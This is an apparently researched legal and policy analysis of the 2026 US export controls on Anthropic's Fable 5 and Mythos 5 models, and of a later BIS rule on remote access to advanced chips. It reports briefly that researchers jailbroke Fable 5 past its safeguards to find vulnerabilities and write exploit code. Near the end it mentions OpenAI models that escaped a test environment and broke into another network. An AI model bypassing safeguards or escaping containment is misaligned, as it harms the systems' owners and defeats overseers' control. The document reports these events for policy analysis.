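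Anthropic traces the letter to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had used a jailbreak on Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way of bypassing a model's safeguards.

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. It did not describe the flaw. The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on social media that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly," according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

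Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, said that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration the company had reviewed exposed a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30, after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It reported that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested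 could write the same exploit code.

The company ran these tests itself, and they cover only the jailbreak in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts nevertheless supported Anthropic and asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

Even if Anthropic's tests are right, they do not settle whether the government should have acted. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between restricting a model only if it adds substantially to what an adversary can already do and restricting any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic relied on the first approach. Hoefer notes in favor of the second that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated," so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But a government that takes the second approach has to explain why it did not restrict comparable models, and Rozenshtein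 (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, cites reports that officials had no plans to do so.

The decision may also have reflected fears that an organization linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Hoefer notes that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue. Some observers suspected a political motive instead, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

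### Exemption, withdrawal and lawsuit

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and the conditions for restoring access, and asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They requested answers by June 26.

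On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. NDTV reported that the company had built its platform on Anthropic's tools and that its developers in Canada had lost access. Legion argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the case.

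Lutnick relaxed the license requirement on June 26. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a license to its own foreign employees, and to the organizations on an attached list and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list "at any time." The requirement for Fable 5 did not change.

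On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government expanded early access to certain future models and their safeguards. According to DW, Lutnick's letter tied the withdrawal to commitments by the company, including one to detect and address security risks proactively.

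Fable 5 returned on July 1. Mythos 5 no longer required a license, but it remained limited to approved US organizations while Anthropic coordinated with the government on giving it to more partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use the model after giving up legal control.

Legion dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7. No court ruled on the letter.

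### Whether a model is an item

The 2018 Act covers exports of commodities, software and technology. A model's weights fit the definition of technology, and the program that runs them is software. Both were subject to the EAR because they were in the United States. Commerce did not need an ECCN for them because section 744.22(b) of the EAR, one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited, applies to any item subject to the regulations.

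But Lutnick named the models rather than their weights or code. The law firm Mayer Brown writes in an analysis on Mondaq that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The EAR's definition lists "models" as one form technology can take, but the word was there by 1996 and cannot have been meant for modern AI.

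This omission barely weakens a control on weights, since nobody can use the model's program without them. It matters more if Commerce wanted to control what the model can do, because skill at finding software flaws is not a commodity, a program or a piece of information.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published software. That argument looks weak because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy, and software counts as published only if people may pass it on. The essay also assumes that BIS had already rescinded 4E091, the entry for model weights. The entry was still in the regulations but would have been of little use here because it did not cover customers' access to a hosted model.

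### Whether an answer releases the model

Lutnick used the EAR's ordinary export categories, which HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists. The table applies them to a model running on a server in the United States.

| Transaction | Clear example | When a customer sends a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the model out of the United States | Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Canada | The weights stay on the server, and only an answer leaves |
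| Sending it from one foreign country to another | A Canadian company sends its copy to Japan | No copy exists abroad |
| Transferring it within a foreign country | A Canadian company gives its copy to another one | No copy exists abroad |
| Releasing it to a foreign person in the United States | Anthropic shows the weights to a Canadian engineer | The customer sees an answer, not the weights |

Anthropic could therefore have argued that the letter restricted handing over the models and did not affect ordinary customers. It had good reason not to try, since it had little time and faced a threat of prosecution. Lutnick's second letter also suggests that he meant the first to cover access. He wrote that safeguards were good enough for certain partners "to access" Mythos 5, so he dropped the license requirement for exporting it to them.

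BIS's definitions make this position difficult to defend. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. BIS also said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Whether there is a release depends on what the foreign person actually learns. Someone who asks Fable 5 to correct a contract learns nothing about its weights, architecture or source code.

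The rule on deemed exports supports the same conclusion, because it excludes object code. A customer who can only send questions to a program on someone else's server receives even less than a foreign employee who can run a compiled copy. BIS had also advised for years that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access.

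Commerce's best reply is based on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' capabilities by querying them systematically. A company that collects enough answers may reproduce much of what makes the weights valuable without seeing them. Its access is actual rather than potential, since it receives the answers. Commerce could argue that export law fails to protect a model's capabilities if it protects only the file containing the weights.

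The Harvard essay answers that BIS does not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to source code. Distillation also produces a new model, with its own weights, that imitates the original's answers without revealing the original's weights. Because distillation takes a very large number of queries, it would justify limits on bulk users or on particular Chinese companies more readily than a ban on a lawyer in Toronto who wants help with a brief.

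Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a hosted model gives people abroad access to a capability without sending the technology abroad. That may be a good reason to change the law, but under the definitions in force in June 2026, Commerce had a weak case that access alone was an export.

### Answers as technology

Commerce could have avoided this difficulty by controlling the answers instead of the model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that an answer may be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Just Security cites code for a missile guidance system and schematics for an advanced radar component as examples. Sending such an answer to a customer abroad would be an export of technology in the usual sense, and the customer would certainly have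 received it. Some answers could also fall under the State Department's rules on arms exports.

This theory requires a separate decision about each answer. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says that outputs can be controlled "on a transaction-by-transaction basis." A poem written for a customer in Canada is not subject to the EAR, and neither is an answer that only repeats published information. Detailed instructions for making a controlled chip might be subject to them, and whether they needed a license would depend on the instructions and the customer's country.

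Lutnick's letter did not refer to outputs or name any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone build. The Harvard essay adds that answers a model has not yet produced count only as potential access, which BIS had said was not a release.

According to Rozenshtein, Commerce would have needed to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legality of the letter would then depend partly on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed. A court would also have to accept that BIS may require licenses for many harmless answers, most of them outside its jurisdiction, to stop a few that are within it.

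### Military intelligence and the rest of the world

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But Lutnick applied the requirement to every country and every foreign person, which the firm calls "without precedent."

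Commerce could defend the wider requirement by pointing to the word "diversion." An item can reach Chinese intelligence through a buyer in a friendly country, and online access makes this easy. The R Street Institute, which criticized the letter, notes that Anthropic did not ask users their nationality and that users could disguise their location with ordinary software. If nobody can tell which foreign accounts are safe, any of them might be a route to China. Officials also reportedly worried that one of Anthropic's partners, a South Korean telecommunications company, had close links to China.

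But the same reasoning would apply to almost any product that people use online, and the list of countries in section 744.22 would then restrict very little. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce usually sends is-informed letters about particular customers or other parties. Commerce could have required licenses for users it suspected, or told Anthropic to identify its customers before restoring their access. The letter also left Americans free to forward the models' answers to anyone abroad.

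A worldwide license requirement makes more sense for the weights than for customers' use of the model. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can pass it to a Chinese intelligence service, which could then run the model without Anthropic's safeguards or monitoring. Anthropic can end a customer's access by closing the account. Section 744.22(b) could plausibly support requiring a license to send weights to an ally, but it gives much less support to requiring one each time a foreigner asks the model a question.

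### Interim controls without a public process

Lutnick's other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. The government can impose such a control by letter, but apparently only after identifying the technology through a process that includes public comment. The House members asked whether Commerce had completed that process for the two models and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

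Kessler gave a partial answer on July 14, saying that Commerce had held no interagency review and did not need one because is-informed letters do not follow the procedure for license applications. His answer fairly describes how such letters usually work, but it does not explain how the models became an identified technology under section 4817.

BIS asked for public comments on artificial intelligence as a whole in November 2018, and Commerce might cite that request in reply. But asking about a broad field does not identify a technology within it, and BIS did not use that consultation to declare all AI models subject to control. The text is better read as requiring identification first, even if this makes the power less useful in an emergency.

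The House members also asked about section 4813(a)(15), which lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a license and sets no test for doing so. Using that provision would have avoided the question of identification, but it would still have required an export.

IEEPA reaches further in this respect. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Treasury has used it to restrict the supply of certain cloud-based services to Russia. But Treasury sanctions rest on a different statute, and Commerce could not simply adopt their definition of a transaction. IEEPA also protects informational materials, and Legion argued that this protection applied to its case. Section 4813(b) of the 2018 Act carries the protection over, although the Harvard essay treats it as something the EAR lack. Commerce would therefore have had to answer Legion's argument under either law.

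A court might not have reached all these questions. The limits on judicial review in section 4821 would have made it hard for Legion to argue that Commerce had acted arbitrarily or on poor evidence. Its claim that Commerce had exceeded the 2018 Act was more promising, because courts sometimes hear such claims despite those limits. If access is not an export, Commerce was using its export licensing power to restrict something else.

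### Foreign employees

The letter had its firmest legal basis for foreign employees of Anthropic who worked with model weights. A Canadian engineer on a work visa who handles a model's weights in San Francisco receives technology inside the United States, which is a deemed export. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. Applying the letter to a Canadian in the finance department who only types questions into Fable 5 raises the same legal doubts as applying it to a customer. Lutnick's letter did not distinguish between the two employees. Employees with green cards could keep their access because they are not foreign persons under the Act.

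Rozenshtein warned that the requirement might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. A lasting rule would also make it harder for American developers to recruit abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule had exempted permanent regular employees of American companies from the start. Anthropic's foreign staff had to wait two weeks for an exemption, and it covered only Mythos 5.

The letter also revived the industry's fear that the government would bar foreign employees of American developers from the most advanced models. Administration officials had considered such a ban but dropped it from a June executive order after companies objected, according to reporting cited in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter instead told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security,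 including by helping them vet personnel. Vetting can address the risk that a particular employee poses, whereas a ban on all foreign staff would exclude a longtime engineer from Canada along with a recent hire with ties to a Chinese intelligence service.

Customers faced a similar problem with their own workers. The letter was addressed only to Anthropic, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to evaluate whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. If Anthropic had restored access only for Americans, a business like Legion would have had to stop its Canadian developers from using a tool that their American colleagues could use.

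### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which developers could show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. R Street notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and says the letter amounts to just such a system. Kessler saw the order and the letter as complementary, telling the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

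A company that doubts the government's legal authority still has to consider what it would lose in a sudden shutdown while it waits for a court to rule. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and called the limit a short-term step.

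At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both the economies building on American AI and the American companies themselves, according to *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* in the National Law Review.

Kessler described the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for reviewing advanced models across the government (Swift, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, 2026). In August, a group of senators complained about the process and the lack of transparency (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They still wanted the government involved. OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into another organization's network, and the senators wrote that Washington could not be "passive" as such capabilities emerged.

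Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS control future models more openly, by setting technical thresholds and publishing them under the temporary 0Y521 classification, which it had used for satellite-imagery software. Developers would then know in advance which models were controlled, although a new classification would not make access to a model an export. In November 2026, BIS instead removed 4E091, the entry it had written for model weights, in a rule that extended its controls on remote access to chips.

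## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

In January 2009, BIS advised that a company renting out computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customer, because it was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." BIS applied the same reasoning in two later opinions. In 2011, it said a cloud provider did not need a deemed export license just because foreign administrators ran the servers where customers kept controlled technology. In 2014, it said letting customers use a program on a provider's server without downloading it was not an export of the program. WilmerHale describes the 2009 advice as widely cited guidance for cloud computing in general.

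This advice mattered far more after October 2023, because a company headquartered in China then needed a license to buy an H100 anywhere in the world but could apparently rent one. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review, as companies there built data centers to serve customers in China. Smugglers probably took some of these chips too, but there was less reason to smuggle chips if renting them looked lawful.

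BIS restricted a small part of this trade in May 2025, on the day it announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Its guidance said that exporters might need a license if they knew a cloud provider would use their chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and knew the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A Chinese company training a model for commercial use could still rent the chips.

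In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS a broader power by adding remote access to the transactions it may control under the 2018 Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS supported the bill. The bill had not become law by November 18, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

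The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which means it took effect on publication, November 19, while BIS was still collecting comments. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Who drafted it probably has no legal effect, because the Commerce Department issued it.

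The rule uses "super intelligence," or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence." A footnote attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. BIS defines the controlled chips by the same ECCNs as before, so the new term does not limit the rule to future systems more capable than people.

### The data-center control

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Group D:5. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips involved. No license exception applies. The control covers items in 3A090 and 4A090, the related .z items, and associated software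 and technology, but not separate high-bandwidth memory.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center exceeds the threshold of 12,000,000 with 758 of them. That is about 95 eight-chip servers, which draw roughly 1 megawatt, not counting cooling. BIS's guidance of May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centers of more than 10 megawatts. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so only 223 are needed, and they fit in four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

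WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let many buyers receive more than twice as much computing power each year without a license. However, that rule would have limited what a buyer could receive in a year, while the new rule limits what a data center makes available to Chinese customers at any time.

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model have a combined TPP of about 32.4 million. A company renting 757 H100s would need about 2.7 times as long to do the same calculations. The threshold would therefore slow a project of that size but not prevent it. It is a more serious obstacle to the larger training runs that have followed. It also restricts running finished models for many users, which BIS gave as one of its aims.

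TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer who rents 758 H100s for a weekend is over the threshold, while one who rents 700 for a year is not, although the second can do far more training. Chips outside 3A090, such as the H20, do not appear to count, so a Chinese company could apparently rent any number of H20s abroad without triggering this control.

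### Capacity split between sites

BIS expected that operators would divide capacity among several buildings, so the threshold also applies across "linked data centers." According to Morrison Foerster, separate sites count as linked if they pool their capacity, spread work among themselves and keep copies of the same data so that they run as one system, and a digital connection between them is enough.

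Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s in Norway and another 400 in Finland to a company in Shenzhen. Each site provides 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP, or about half the threshold. Together they provide 12,665,600. If the operator's software can send the customer's work to whichever site has free chips, the sites are linked, and anyone supplying additional advanced chips to either site needs a license. If the sites share nothing except an owner, each counts separately and neither exceeds the threshold.

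The limit applies to each data center, not to a customer's total use. The Shenzhen company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators and have 3,500 in all. If it connected them for a single training run, BIS could argue that the company had linked the data centers. It could still use the five groups for separate jobs. Clusters exposed a similar weakness in the computer controls of the 1990s.

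It is also unclear whether an operator has to add its customers together. WilmerHale describes the threshold as a total for all the restricted companies that use a data center, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it in terms of a single company's access. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each at the same site would exceed the threshold only on WilmerHale's reading. A careful operator would add them together until BIS clarifies this.

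### Customers' customers

Exporters can normally rely on what a buyer tells them unless they see a red flag, but Section 744.24 requires a supplier to obtain information about the data center's checks on its own customers. This includes whether people or companies in Macau or Group D:5 directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. BIS included control as well as ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

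BIS also interpreted the words "to or for" broadly. In the rule's introduction, it said they cover a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in the training or provides models to the company. For example, a Japanese AI developer might rent 1,000 H100s in Norway to adapt a model for a bank in Beijing. The Norwegian operator would have no Chinese customer, but its chip supplier would need a license if the supplier knew about the arrangement.

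The phrase about providing models is the hardest to interpret. Read literally, it could cover a Japanese developer that trains a model for its home market and sells one subscription to a company in Shanghai. BIS probably did not intend to count all the computing power behind such a model, but Holland & Knight's account of the introduction includes no method for dividing that computing power between Chinese and other users.

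Suppliers must also notify the recipients of chips they ship without a license. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must state that the recipient will need its own license if it later uses the chips to provide computing power above the threshold to restricted companies. A data-center owner who receives this notice cannot easily claim ignorance of the rule.

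Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the information they now need. A cloud contract may identify the customer but not the customer's clients, and operators often promise not to look at what customers compute. An operator may have to renegotiate these contracts before its supplier will deliver more servers.

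### The recommender exclusion

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems," which choose the products, posts or videos that a user sees. Online retailers and social media companies run these systems on the same kinds of chips that developers use to train language models, but BIS said the systems do not pose the same national security threat.

The exclusion applies only if the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese shopping company could rent 2,000 H100s in Germany to decide which shoes to show each customer. It would lose the exclusion if it also used them to write shoe descriptions, because the definition does not cover systems that generate new content.

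This exclusion protects a large civilian business, but it is hard to enforce. The supplier cannot tell from the hardware whether the company trains a language model at night, when fewer people are shopping. BIS depends mainly on reports, contracts, and whatever the operator knows about how its servers are used.

### Licenses for five countries and the UAE

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, regardless of who will use them. BIS found that shipments there carried a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

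Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country rule if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, but they are not exempt from section 744.24. For example, a supplier can ship H100s to an American cloud company in Malaysia without a license under the country rule, but section 744.24 requires one if the supplier knows that the company will rent 758 of them to a Chinese customer.

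BIS warned that if a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require licenses for more of its chip purchases or give it a less favorable position in the export control system. BIS may also put companies there on the Entity List. Import restrictions fall outside chip licensing and would require authority from another law.

Holland & Knight reports a separate license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions in which every party is on a preapproved list. BIS had already extended the chip controls to Group D:4, which includes the UAE, in 2023, so the exception is probably the more important change. It lets approved companies receive chips there without applying for a license each time.

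### Shipments and installed chips

BIS called the data-center control "a logical extension of existing controls." The legal basis for this claim is much stronger for chips that suppliers are about to ship than for chips already running in a data center.

| Situation | What happens to the chip | BIS's authority |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships servers to a center in Norway that will serve Chinese customers above the threshold | It crosses a border | Strong |
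| A supplier ships servers to Malaysia | It crosses a border | Strong |
| An operator in Norway sells installed servers to a neighbor that serves such customers | It gets a new owner | Strong |
| An operator starts renting installed chips to such customers | It stays in place, but its use changes | Arguable |
| An operator keeps serving the Chinese customers it had before the rule | It stays in place, and its use continues | Weak |

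In the first two cases, BIS uses its ordinary power over exports and reexports. End-use controls have long required exporters to consider what a buyer will do with an item, and a plan to rent it out is no different in principle from a plan to put it in a missile. Even the 2009 advice is consistent with this part of the rule, because BIS had said only that the provider's service was not an export and had not exempted shipments of chips to the provider from controls.

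BIS can also restrict remote access through the terms of a license. The January 2026 policy for H200 sales in China and Macau already requires buyers to have procedures to block some remote users (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A buyer who accepts such terms to get a chip has little reason to object that they concern a service.

The dispute concerns chips that stay where they are. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of a chip lawfully installed in an overseas data center. A customer in a restricted country later rents its computing power. BIS considers this an in-country transfer because the chip goes "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use." The owner or operator must then get a license, even if it played no part in importing the chip.

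BIS has a reasonable argument based on the words of the law. The definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use, and the EAR already had that definition when Congress passed the 2018 Act. If a factory in Germany imports an American machine to make water pumps and later uses it to make parts for a foreign nuclear weapons program, BIS can treat the change as a transfer even though the machine has not moved.

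The cloud operator can reply that its chips do the same work in December as in October, running calculations for paying customers. The factory owner used its own machine for a different purpose, whereas only the customer has changed in the data center. If a change of customer is enough, BIS could regulate almost any service that a foreign company performs with controlled American equipment by defining service to certain customers as a prohibited end use.

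A broad reading of "end use" would fit poorly with the rest of the Act. Congress gave BIS a separate power over activities that do not involve an export, but limited it to US persons and six subjects. A Norwegian data-center operator is not a US person, and commercial AI training is not one of the six subjects. The broad reading would let BIS avoid both limits whenever a service depended on a controlled item.

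BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also hurts its case, though an agency may support a bill just to remove doubt. BIS had also told companies for 17 years that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, and an agency's reading carries less weight if it has changed.

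BIS probably has the authority to require a license when an operator dedicates a large block of installed chips to a restricted company for the first time. The company then controls what those chips do, so it is natural to call it their new user. The argument is weaker when many customers use the same chips and a Chinese company's share rises from 700 to 758.

#### The 90-day deadline

Operators that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, they may "face future export restrictions." BIS cannot easily cite a change of use, because these operators are doing what they did before. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that such a license would lift.

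The older headquarters test gives no reason to require a license from some of these operators, even though BIS now reads it as covering a data center where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. An operator that rents 2,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies, for example, is well below half but far above the new threshold. BIS might say that other operators were already violating the headquarters test.

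The deadline makes more sense as a condition for future supply. The data-center control covers shipments to any center that "is providing" computing power above the threshold, so an operator that keeps its Chinese customers cannot get additional advanced chips without a license. BIS can also stop shipments by letter or by putting the operator on the Entity List. Neither step requires BIS to show that renting out the old chips was illegal. Most operators have to replace and expand their hardware regularly, so they have a strong reason to apply.

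The 90-day limit is also a change from the guidance of May 31, 2026, which did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the new rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for the transition period. For example, an operator that signed a contract before publication but had not yet switched on the servers does not know whether it has until February.

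#### Data centers in the United States

The rule does not cover data centers in the United States because BIS based the control on exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A chip in Texas has not been exported, and an in-country transfer has to take place in a foreign country. National Law Review reaches the same conclusion about computing power rented from a US facility. A company in Shenzhen could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24, while renting 758 in Norway could require a license.

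Leaving out American data centers is odd if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. US authorities can inspect a data center in Texas more easily than one abroad, and American operators remain subject to the limits on supporting weapons programs and foreign intelligence services. But those limits would not stop ordinary commercial training. The Remote Access Security Act would have closed this gap, since it covers foreigners' remote use of an item wherever the item is. The omission suggests that BIS saw a limit to how broadly it could interpret the existing definitions.

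### Early reactions

Most of the early published analysis comes from law firms, whose clients sell chips, run data centers or rent them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called the rule the most significant expansion of advanced-computing controls under the Trump administration so far. Katten stressed that data centers in allied countries can still buy American chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) concluded that BIS now treats remote access as a form of diversion, comparable to shipping the chips to China.

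The strongest objections concern BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements, which Morrison Foerster called "contestable." A company that now reports its old contracts to BIS may be admitting to a violation that a court would not recognize. Holland & Knight told companies throughout the chip and AI supply chain to prepare for enforcement inquiries, partly because both parties in Congress want stricter controls.

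Chinese companies can still apply for licenses under section 744.24, and BIS reviews those applications case by case. By contrast, it presumes denial when a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia applies to buy an H200. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting permission to rent advanced chips abroad than to own them there. The rule's effect will depend largely on how many licenses BIS grants and whether it can decide on existing arrangements before the February deadline.

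Comments close on January 19, 2027, because the sixtieth day after publication is a federal holiday. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for companies that comment. BIS can revise either later, but suppliers and operators must comply in the meantime.
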